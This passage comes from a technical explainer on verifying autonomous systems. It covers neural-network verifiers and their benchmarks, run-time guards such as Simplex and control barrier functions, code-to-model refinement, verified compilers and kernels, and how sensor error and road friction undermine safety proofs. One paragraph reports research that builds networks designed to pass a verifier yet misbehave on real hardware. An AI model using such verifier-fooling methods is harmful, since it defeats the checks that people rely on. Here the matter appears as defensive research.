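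Every extra neuron doubles the number of cases, and 300 neurons give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their solver, Reluplex, splits a neuron into its two cases only if it cannot solve the problem without doing so. It also keeps narrowing the range of each neuron's sum. If $x$ lies between 0.5 and 1 in the tiny network, for example, both neurons' states are known and no split is necessary. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

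Reluplex proved the property above for all 42 networks to which it applied, using 52,080 splits and taking almost eight hours. Five other properties held for every network on which Katz and colleagues tested them. The solver proved another property for 41 networks but timed out on four, and it timed out on the only network to which a further property applied. It found a case in which a network disagreed with the original table, a fault that simulations had already suggested and that the developers planned to remove by retraining. Thirty-five networks violated the remaining property, but Katz and colleagues later judged their behaviour acceptable, so the specification was wrong.

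The properties guarantee less than they appear to. In the head-on example, the proof establishes that the network does not report "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by only 3 degrees per second, so turning is unlikely to help.

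Proving that aircraft avoid each other requires following the encounter over time. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used network verifiers to determine which advisories a network could give, then computed every way the encounter could unfold. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe when aircraft movements were limited. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

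### What the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds for many neurons at once on a graphics processor and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose.

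In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Many of the problems concern local robustness. Others ask whether an output stays within a range, whether it rises when an input rises, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. Results varied widely:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
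|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Distance to a car in a generated image | 0.5 to 68 million | 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

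A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In some of the VGGNet16 problems only one pixel changes, whereas transformers, a type of network that many current AI systems use, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The problems about distance resemble the *CAMUS* proposal. One network draws a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture, so the verifier has to consider only the five numbers that control the drawing.

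The 94% is a share of selected problems. Participants vote on which sets of problems count, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets. It also removed many easy problems from some of those seven, which lowers the share. The problems also change from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets in the main part. A rising percentage would therefore not reliably measure progress.

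The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, which made ten such errors elsewhere, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties. The organisers could not refute this, because the designers of that set had filtered out nearly all problems with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors in the main part, although its developers had the AI system Claude write it in two months.

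None of these problems covers a complete driving system in traffic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as infeasible, and recommends adding a guard that acts while the system is running.

### A verified guard around an unverified network

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this architecture as an unverified controller for normal operation, a monitor that checks for imminent danger, and a switch that can transfer control to a simple backup controller.

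Suppose a network flies a drone towards a no-fly zone and gives a new command every half second. The fallback is to brake at $b = 4$ m/s² until the drone hovers. At each step:

1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor calculates the drone's distance $d$ from the zone and its speed $v$ towards the zone after half a second of that acceleration.
3. The monitor tests whether the drone could still stop in time from there, that is, whether $d \ge v^2/2b$.
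4. If so, the switch passes the command on. If not, the drone brakes for the next half second.

At 20 metres from the zone and 10 m/s, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it is still safe. If the network outputs a command to hold this speed, the drone will be 15 metres away and still need 12.5 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the drone will be 14.75 metres away at 11 m/s and need 15.1 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command while the drone can still stop in time.

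Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the drone out of the zone permanently. The invariant is that the drone's state is always in $R$. It holds at the start if the drone takes off from a state in $R$. The monitor accepts a command only after checking that the next state is in $R$. If it rejects the command, the fallback takes over from a state in $R$, and the next state is also in $R$ because a drone that has begun a successful stop can still complete it half a second later. The argument requires a correct model of the drone's motion, accurate readings of $d$ and $v$, and a monitor, switch and fallback that work.

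The network does not appear in the proof, so its size is irrelevant. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the unverified controller could also be a human pilot, and describes run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term.

Finding a good fallback can be difficult because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody needs to prove the backup controller safe in advance if the guard checks its plans during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

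In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions.

RSS suits this design, with its proper response as the fallback. A monitor could reject any learned planner's command that would make the gap unsafe. The proof would then depend on RSS's assumptions about the front car.

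### Control barrier functions

A guard can also correct a command instead of replacing it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a test design in which the guard leaves safe commands unchanged and adjusts unsafe ones to the closest safe command. Control barrier functions are one way to calculate that command.

Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the simplest version, a command $u$ is permissible in state $x$ if

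$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the machine comes to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

For the drone, a suitable choice is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance that would remain after a full stop. While the drone is moving towards the zone, the inequality limits its acceleration $a$ to

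$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 metres and 10 m/s, $h$ is 7.5 metres. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the drone must brake by at least 1 m/s². With $\alpha = 2$, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so a larger $\alpha$ makes the guard intervene later.

The Simplex monitor rejected that acceleration because the command would have lasted for half a second, while the inequality is for a guard that recalculates continuously. Real computers recalculate at intervals, so engineers have to add a margin. They must also choose $h$ so that a permissible command always exists. Full braking always satisfies this inequality, but with $h = d$ the guard could require more braking than the drone can produce.

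### Guards in flight

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It contains no neural network. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, which is strong evidence that a guard can work in daily service. Calculating an intervention rate would also require the number of flights and of needless takeovers.

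Engineers have tested other guards in flight. Ancel (2024) describes NASA test flights in which a drone's onboard software detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres in response. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns control barrier functions on VISTA, an F-16 converted into a research aircraft.

Judging a guard requires counting the ordinary actions it blocks as well as the dangerous ones. For example, the Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues tested on recordings blocked every manipulated write to a medical record, but also blocked nearly all ordinary writes.

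### Wrong readings and needless interventions

The most serious objection to guards is that they depend on perception. If the camera software misses a pedestrian and the guard uses the same list of objects as the planner, both will treat the road as clear. The car can then hit the pedestrian even though the invariant holds in the software's model of the road.

One reply is to give the guard its own sensors and a simpler task. To avoid a collision, it only needs to detect that something solid is ahead and measure how far away it is, which radar or laser scanners can do without a definition of "pedestrian". The guard may still miss things, for example a child about to run out from behind a van, and it cannot enforce rules that depend on what an object is, such as giving way at a crossing.

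Another reply is to allow for errors of a known size. If the drone's distance reading may be 3 metres too high, the monitor can subtract 3 metres. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, it would then reject even the proposal to hold speed, because only 12 metres would remain after half a second and the drone needs 12.5. The true distance would usually have been sufficient. Wider margins protect against larger errors but cause more needless braking, which on a road can itself lead to a crash.

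The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with this by having it act only after a human pilot would have acted. This works because its fallback, a violent manoeuvre, needs little time. A car on a wet road has no equivalent, so it must brake earlier or drive more slowly. Engineers can also train the network to stay away from the guard's limits, as Phan and colleagues do, so that the guard intervenes less often.

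### Guards in driving systems

An end-to-end driving network may not produce a list of objects for a guard to use, so the guard needs its own perception system or extra outputs from the network. If the guard relies on the network's outputs, the network's mistakes can affect it.

Companies have published only outlines of their solutions. Waymo said in December 2025 that a separate layer in its cars checks the trajectories its learned model generates. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a Mercedes-Benz car that has both an end-to-end network and a conventional driving system. An evaluator switches control to the conventional system when its confidence in the network is too low.

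Both descriptions resemble Simplex, but they omit the rule that the check applies, its assumptions about other drivers and how often it intervenes. As Huang described it, Nvidia's switch depends on confidence. The Simplex proof instead requires checking that the fallback could still prevent a crash after the network's next command. A network can be confident and wrong, so a switch based on confidence alone would not give the same guarantee. Nvidia's evaluator may also test for a safe fallback, but outsiders cannot tell from Huang's description.

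## From the proved model to the running code

Most of the proofs so far are about models, but a flight computer runs a program. A fault in any of the software and hardware layers between the two can make the machine do something that the theorem appears to rule out.

| Level | What can break the result | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The design permits a step that the specification forbids | Model checking or a proof about the design |
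| Source code | A programmer leaves out a case, or splits one step of the model into several | Refinement, automatic code generation, or testing the program against the model |
| Compiled program | The compiler translates the source code wrongly | A verified compiler, or a proof about the compiled program itself |
| Operating system | Another program overwrites the controller's memory | A verified kernel |
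| Processor | A design fault, a flipped bit or a late result | Duplicate hardware and timing analysis |

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold for the real machine, but that nobody has proved correct. Each remedy in the table makes it smaller, but none removes it.

### Refinement and driverless trains

Refinement is a proof that a program does only what the model allows. Suppose the drone's program stores its distance from the no-fly zone as a whole number of centimetres, $D$, rounded down, while the model uses metres, $d$. The engineer first writes down how the two are related:

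$$J(d, D):\quad D \le 100\,d < D + 1.$$

The engineer then has to prove, for every step from $D$ to $D'$ that the program can take,

$$J(d,D) \wedge \textit{Program}(D,D') \;\rightarrow\; \exists d'\,\big(\textit{Model}(d,d') \wedge J(d',D')\big).$$

Each step of the program must match a step that the model permits. If the programmer types 800 where the model has 20 metres, the proof fails, because at $D = 900$ the program may fly on towards the zone when the model requires the drone to hover or back away. This kind of refinement rules out bad steps but doesn't make the drone do anything useful. A program that always hovers would pass, because the model never forbids hovering.

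The B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s, applies this idea to whole programs. Engineers start with an abstract description and refine it in stages until it is written in a restricted language, simple enough for a translator to turn into ordinary code. At each stage, software lists the formulas that need proof, called proof obligations. A prover proves most of them automatically, and people use it to prove the rest.

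ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, describe its best-known use, on the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro. The proved software locates trains, supervises their speed, manages their movement authorities and brakes automatically. It took 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, of which people had to prove 8.1%, or about 2,250. The shuttle at Roissy airport needed 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but only 3.3% of them, about 1,440, required manual work. In both projects a certified translator generated the Ada code. The teams did no unit testing of the safety-critical components, though they still tested the integrated system.

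Line 14 opened in 1998. Its developers later reported that neither the tests after the proof nor the first nine years of service had revealed a fault in the proved software. That is a good record, but it is self-reported. ter Beek and colleagues add that Alstom's Urbalis 400, a signalling product that also came out of this work, runs on more than 100 lines. This shows that the method is practical at scale, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails. One of the survey's authors works for CLEARSY, which makes the main B tool.

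Siemens used B for the Canarsie Line of the New York subway and concluded that the whole development had cost less than it would have with conventional methods. Elsewhere, use of B for software has declined, partly because few people have the expertise.

A refinement proof starts from the software's specification, so it can't detect an error in the specified algorithm. Alstom's engineers had a B proof that the trackside controller of Urbalis 400 met its specification, but no proof that the algorithm kept trains apart. They therefore worked with CLEARSY to build a second model in Event-B, which extends B to whole systems. This model relates the trains' actual positions to the zones that the software calculates for them.

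### DAIDALUS: a proved model and tested code

NASA used a less laborious method to get from model to code for DAIDALUS, software that helps the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft stay away from other traffic. NASA has published the code and the proofs, and the American standard for such systems, DO-365, includes the software in an appendix.

DAIDALUS rests on a formula for when two aircraft are too close. With the default settings that Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, gave in 2015, and ignoring a vertical timing term set to zero, they have lost their "well clear" status if

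$$\big(r \le 4000 \;\vee\; (m \le 4000 \wedge 0 \le \tau \le 35)\big) \;\wedge\; |h| \le 450.$$

Here $r$ is their horizontal distance in feet, $m$ is how close they would come horizontally if neither changed course, and $h$ is their height difference. The quantity $\tau$ approximates the time in seconds until they are close. For two aircraft flying straight at each other at the same height with closing speed $c$, $\tau$ equals $(r^2 - 4000^2)/(rc)$. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, they lose well-clear status when they are about 28,600 feet (4.7 nautical miles) apart.

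NASA researchers proved properties of this formula while a standards panel was still choosing among candidate definitions. One is that the formula always gives both aircraft the same result. Another is that two aircraft on straight courses lose well-clear status at most once. Dutle (2024) explains that this means an alert will not disappear and then come back. According to NASA, these properties helped eliminate two of the three proposed definitions.

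The software also works out which headings the pilot should avoid. The team proved in the theorem prover PVS that the model marks a turn as a conflict exactly when the turn would make the aircraft lose well-clear status within a set time. The theorem assumes that the other aircraft fly straight at constant speed.

Programmers then wrote Java and C++ versions that closely follow the PVS model. Muñoz and colleagues compared the model and the code on the same 95 difficult encounters, developed by the US Air Force, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA. They ran each encounter in two modes, with an average of 180 time steps per run, or about 34,000 steps in all. Where the outputs were ranges of manoeuvres, they picked 400 random points in each range and counted the ranges as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. Fewer than 0.1% of the steps, or at most 34, failed the comparison.

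Muñoz and colleagues say that this gives them high confidence in the code. It is good evidence, since a misread formula would probably show up somewhere in 34,000 steps, but it is weaker than refinement, which covers every input. The 95 encounters may not include the unusual geometry needed to trigger a fault, and the 1% tolerance can hide a small error at the edge of a range, where the pilot's choice matters most.

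FlashProve, a recent prototype from Anthropic and partners, has the same structure, though it comes from outside autonomy. It produces cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It has a slow checker, proved to accept only valid statements, and a fast checker for everyday use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the two agreed on every test proof. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match.

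### Rounding errors

The DAIDALUS proofs are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format,

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0,$$

because the sum in brackets has one binary digit too many and the computer rounds it back down. If it does the subtraction first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

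Such errors matter most when a program compares a number with a threshold. If the threshold is 4,000 feet, the true distance is 4,000.001 feet and the computer gets 3,999.999, the program takes the wrong branch, and its final answer may be off by far more than 0.002 feet. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues consider the earlier testing of DAIDALUS insufficient for this reason. They used NASA's tool PRECiSA to generate C code for the well-clear part from the PVS model, together with a proved limit on the rounding error.

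The tool also makes each comparison stricter. If the error can be at most 0.01 feet, for example, the generated code takes one branch below 3,999.99 feet and the other above 4,000.01. Between those values, it warns that rounding might change the result. Some warnings are false alarms, because the calculated limit is larger than the actual error. Ferreira and colleagues also proved that no number in the generated code becomes too large for its format. They had to split the model into six cases, then write by hand and verify the function that chooses among them.

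Neural networks are more exposed to rounding because they add up thousands of products. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network proved locally robust can still fail because of rounding. They tested image classifiers with a verifier that treats the network's arithmetic as exact. They adjusted each picture's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the answer. They then searched near the limit and found permitted changes that did alter the answer when the network ran on a computer, although the verifier had proved that there were none.

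A verifier that allows for rounding must also account for how the deployed computer will do the sums. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and the software library, and the order can change the result, as the example with 16,777,216 shows. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and behave well under the verifier's arithmetic but badly on the target machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

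Jia and Rinard deliberately chose pictures at the limit of what the verifier could prove, and the later team designed its networks to fool the verifier, so neither result measures how often rounding breaks a proof by accident. For an ordinary network, requiring a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error would be a reasonable defence. A buyer who receives both the network and its certificate from someone else has more reason to worry.

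### Raft: when the algorithm is proved and the programs are not

Engineers have compared proved designs with heavily used code more thoroughly for databases and cloud services than for autonomy logic. Raft is a published algorithm that keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement even when some of the computers fail. It divides time into numbered terms, and the computers may elect at most one leader in each. Researchers have proved Raft correct by hand and by machine.

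Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports that the company Antithesis nevertheless found bugs in every Raft program it tested, including HashiCorp Raft, which underlies several widely used cloud tools. HashiCorp Raft had three bugs. One could make the copies of the data disagree, and the other two could leave a computer or the whole group stuck.

The most serious bug came from an optimisation. The published algorithm assumes that a computer finishes handling one message before it starts on the next. HashiCorp's program handles heartbeats, the short messages by which a leader shows that it is still active, on a separate thread so that they don't have to wait. Suppose a computer in term 5 receives a heartbeat from term 7 and a request to vote in term 9 at almost the same time:

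1. The heartbeat thread sees that 7 is higher than 5 and prepares to record it.
2. The main thread sees the vote request, records term 9 and votes.
3. The heartbeat thread now writes 7 over the 9.
4. When the computer reaches term 9 again, it has lost track of its vote and can vote for someone else.

Two computers can then win the same election. Antithesis' logs show this happening in term 286. In a simpler bug, one of the less serious ones, HashiCorp's program kept a computer's old log in a case where the Raft paper requires the computer to discard it.

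Antithesis sells the testing service that found these bugs, so it benefits if people believe that proofs and ordinary tests are not enough. But it has published its bug report and a test that anyone can run to trigger the faults. An independent paper, *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), also found gaps between model and code in many projects. In ZooKeeper, another coordination service, the model treats a certain action as a single step, while the program splits it into several that run concurrently, so the model cannot show what happens when something else interrupts the action.

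The usual remedy is to write a model of the program as built and then check that the two match. In trace validation, the program records its main events during a test, and a tool checks whether the model allows that sequence. If it does not, either the program or the model is wrong. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes both this method and model-based testing, which uses the model to generate the tests.

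*Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, November 2026) combines trace validation with proof. Antithesis' engineers had the language model Claude Fable 5.2 write models of two production libraries, HashiCorp Raft and etcd-raft, from their source code. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The models had to cover extensions that the standard proof of Raft does not, and etcd-raft deliberately handles changes to group membership differently from the Raft paper. The team kept testing, model checking and attempting proofs, fixing the code or the model each time, until the proofs succeeded and every recorded test run matched the model.

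The proofs establish, among other things, that no term has two leaders. They apply to models of the libraries with Antithesis' fixes and workarounds, so a user of an unpatched version can't rely on them. The match between the models and the code has been tested but not proved, because trace validation covers only recorded runs. An ordering of events that no test produced could still break the program. Antithesis has published both sets of models and proofs for review.

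Trace validation often shows that the model is wrong. Engineers at Microsoft wrote a model of CCF, a framework behind some of the company's cloud services, after the program was built. Kuppe reports in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools* that they found several errors in the model when they checked it against recordings of about 15 tests. A proof about the uncorrected model would not have applied to the actual program.

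### Where verified programs fail

Some research teams have gone further and proved the code itself. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems: IronFleet, Verdi, which implements Raft, and Chapar. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
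| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in two parts |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is the study's best evidence that proof works. They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for these bugs, which they found to be common in mature unverified systems. The comparison is not quite even, because the verified systems were research prototypes, while the unverified ones have far more users to report faults.

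Most of the 16 bugs were violated assumptions. Chapar's algorithm assumes a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but the connecting code used a basic internet protocol that can do both. A single repeated message could restore an old value after a newer one had replaced it. The faulty parts were only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, and Fonseca and colleagues built tests for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For a drone, the equivalent would be the code that passes readings from the navigation receiver to the proved controller. A small team could test that code intensively even if it could never prove everything underneath.

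### Verified compilers and kernels

A compiler turns source code into instructions for the processor, and it can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it generates behave as the source code prescribes. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no bugs in the proved parts of CompCert, though they did find a few in unproved parts of early versions.

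CompCert's theorem does not apply if the C program has undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. It also covers compilation only as far as assembly language, so the assembler and linker remain in the trusted base.

The controller shares its computer with other programs, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps them apart. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel do only what an abstract specification allows. This rules out crashes and many common security holes. Later proofs show that a program cannot change data without permission. For some processors, they also extend the result to the compiled kernel, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

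The original seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that several hundred lines of assembly code and the start-up code are correct. The proofs also apply only to certain configurations, so a team that switches on an unproved option loses the guarantee. Nor do they cover the programs running on the kernel. If the drone's controller has 8 metres where it should have 20, seL4 will still run it.

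DARPA tested how much protection these methods give in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, using seL4 together with languages and tools that prevent common programming errors. A red team of professional attackers had broken into the original vehicles. It had the source code and six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter, but failed to take control.

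On the helicopter, DARPA let the attackers start inside a part of the computer that handled the camera. They could crash that part but could not get out of it or disturb the flight. This is the result one would hope for from seL4's separation proof, and it is more impressive than repelling an attack from outside because it did not depend on every program being secure. Still, one red team's failure in a limited time is weaker evidence than a theorem. The tests also examined only resistance to intruders, not whether the aircraft's own decisions were safe.

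### Timing, hardware faults and updates

A proved controller can also fail if the computer runs it too late. The train in the earlier example was safe if its controller checked at least every two seconds. If the computer is busy and a check comes after three seconds, the train may overrun its authority by about 122 metres, even though the code computed everything correctly. Engineers therefore calculate the longest time that each piece of code can take on a given processor. Modern processors make this hard, because an instruction takes much longer when its data is not in fast memory, and programs on different cores slow each other down.

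Hardware can also change a proved program while it runs. The drone's threshold of 2,000 centimetres is 11111010000 in binary. If radiation flips the first digit, the threshold becomes 976 centimetres, and the drone keeps flying towards the zone when it should hover. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips. Railway and aircraft computers often run the same calculation more than once and go to a safe state if the results differ. Repeating the calculation does not protect against a mistake in the processor's design, since every copy of the processor has it.

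Updates are a more ordinary threat. *Growing a protocol* (2017), a summary of work by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, describes how programmers gradually improve a proved design until it is "essentially" the original and nobody knows whether the guarantees still apply. Ideally they would revise the proof each time, but they rarely do. The etcd-raft project's own formal model, for example, was out of date by November 2026. DAIDALUS has also changed since the 2015 comparison on 95 encounters, and NASA now documents version 2.

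How quickly anyone notices that the code no longer matches the proved model depends on how the two are connected. The seL4 developers rerun their proofs when they change the kernel, and a harmful change to the proved code makes the prover fail. With B, engineers change the model and generate the code again. If people wrote the model by hand, nothing fails when the program changes. The old theorem still holds for the model, but the model no longer matches the running code. Running trace validation on every new version would catch some of these changes, if the tests reach the part that changed.

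## Sensors, physics and the assumptions about the world

A car can crash even if its proof is correct, its code matches the model and its processor runs the code on time. Its sensors may be wrong, or the road and the other drivers may not behave as the model assumes. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file containing a proved model of a bouncing ball, which would not make any real car safer if it were renamed "car".

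According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the condition in each RSS rule may refer only to present quantities, such as the current gap and speeds, so that a car can check it immediately. The car has to estimate these quantities, so the check is only as accurate as its measurements.

### Errors in what the car measures

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second and the rear car needs a gap of 79.1 metres. If it overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, it calculates that 75.3 metres is enough. If it also overestimates the gap by 2 metres, it may follow at a true distance of 73.3 metres, which is 5.8 metres too close.

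Engineers can add a margin for errors of a known size, but sensor noise has no firm limit. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a whole series of readings always has some small chance of being badly wrong. Taking more readings makes this less likely, but a car that must brake within a fraction of a second may not have time to take enough of them to reduce the risk to one failure in a billion hours.

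Missing an object is worse than misjudging its distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent subsystems that can detect each object. If each one misses one object in a thousand, both will miss the same object one time in a million, provided their failures are independent. Heavy rain or an overturned lorry might cause both to fail at once, and the true miss rate could then be much closer to one in a thousand.

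### Slopes, tyres and ice

Koopman and colleagues also examined the braking limits in the RSS formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the work and employed one of the three researchers, so they had no obvious interest in making RSS look bad.

A car's tyres can push against the road with a force of at most $\mu$ times the force that presses the car onto it, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. On a downhill slope at angle $\theta$, the pressing force is a little smaller and gravity pulls the car forwards. If grip is what limits braking, the greatest possible braking rate is

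$$a = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta),$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Suppose that the braking limits in the example, 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, come from their grip on a level road. A hill that drops 6 metres in every 100 reduces them to about 3.4 and 7.4 m/s². With all the other values unchanged, the RSS formula gives these gaps:

| Road and tyres | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
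| Level road | 79.1 m |
| 6% downhill | 95.5 m |
| Level road, rear car has half the grip | 199.3 m |
| 6% downhill, rear car has half the grip | 295.5 m |

A rear car that keeps the level-road gap on the hill follows about 16 metres too closely. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car brakes at only 3.4 m/s², they collide at about 38 km/h.

The two cars can have very different grip on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a snowy road where the front car brakes on a cleared strip while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. This difference would be lost in an average friction value for that stretch. A bend also reduces the braking limit, because the tyres use some of their grip for turning.

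A car may also overestimate its own braking ability, which overheating, a splash from a puddle or worn tyres can reduce. The opposite danger is that the car in front brakes harder than expected. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg can also make a difference. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this is true of every car on public roads.

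### Setting the numbers by condition

A car that assumed the worst possible values everywhere would have to leave enormous gaps. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, into many small regions that they call micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, flat roads and another icy hills. A proof can then cover the worst case within each region's own limits.

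They calculated gaps for cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. The last column below converts some of those gaps into traffic flow, assuming each car is 5 metres long and follows at exactly the required distance.

| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 0.7 g | 26.9 m | 2,820 |
| 0.6 g | 1 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
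| 0.6 g | No limit | 72.4 m | 1,160 |
| 0.3 g | 1 g | 100.1 m | 860 |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 1 g | 695.3 m | 130 |

If the cars had to allow for ice all year, a lane would carry 130 cars an hour, compared with almost 2,000 if they allowed for it only when ice was likely. Removing the assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake would reduce the flow by about 40% even on a good road. Setting the parameters by condition avoids most of the loss of flow on ordinary days, but not in bad weather. Human drivers may also move into the long gaps, forcing the cars behind to slow down to restore them.

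The proposal moves the uncertainty into the choice of region, which Koopman and colleagues would base on probabilities. For example, a car might switch to an ice region before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has not detected any ice. It might also test its brakes occasionally.

Switching late to the assumption of an icy road can be dangerous. A car that follows 40.5 metres behind another on a dry road and then detects ice needs a gap of 695 metres, and the proof for icy roads applies only if the car already has a safe gap. If both cars slow to 36 km/h before they reach the ice, the required gap falls to about 134 metres.

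Recorded traffic can help set the parameters. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies theorem proving to RSS, cites an analysis of RSS parameters on German highways. Such recordings show how people usually drive but contain few emergency stops. If no front car braked harder than 8 m/s² in 10,000 hours of recordings, the true rate of such braking could still be as high as about three times per 10,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence. That is 300 times the rate of fatal accidents that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave for human drivers. Most such stops would not kill anyone, but the recordings alone could not justify treating 8 m/s² as a firm limit.

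### Operating limits as assumptions

An operator can also make an assumption true by keeping its vehicles away from places where the assumption would fail. Two Waymo recalls in 2026 are examples. In the first, according to a letter from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In the second, cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure.

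In the notation of the first section, Waymo added conditions to $A$ without changing the decision logic. This can be quick and effective, but each new condition needs something to enforce it. If a car relies on a weather service to avoid floods, a wrong forecast can put it on a flooded road. Koopman and colleagues note that the weather service then becomes safety-critical.

### ModelPlex: checking whether the proof still applies

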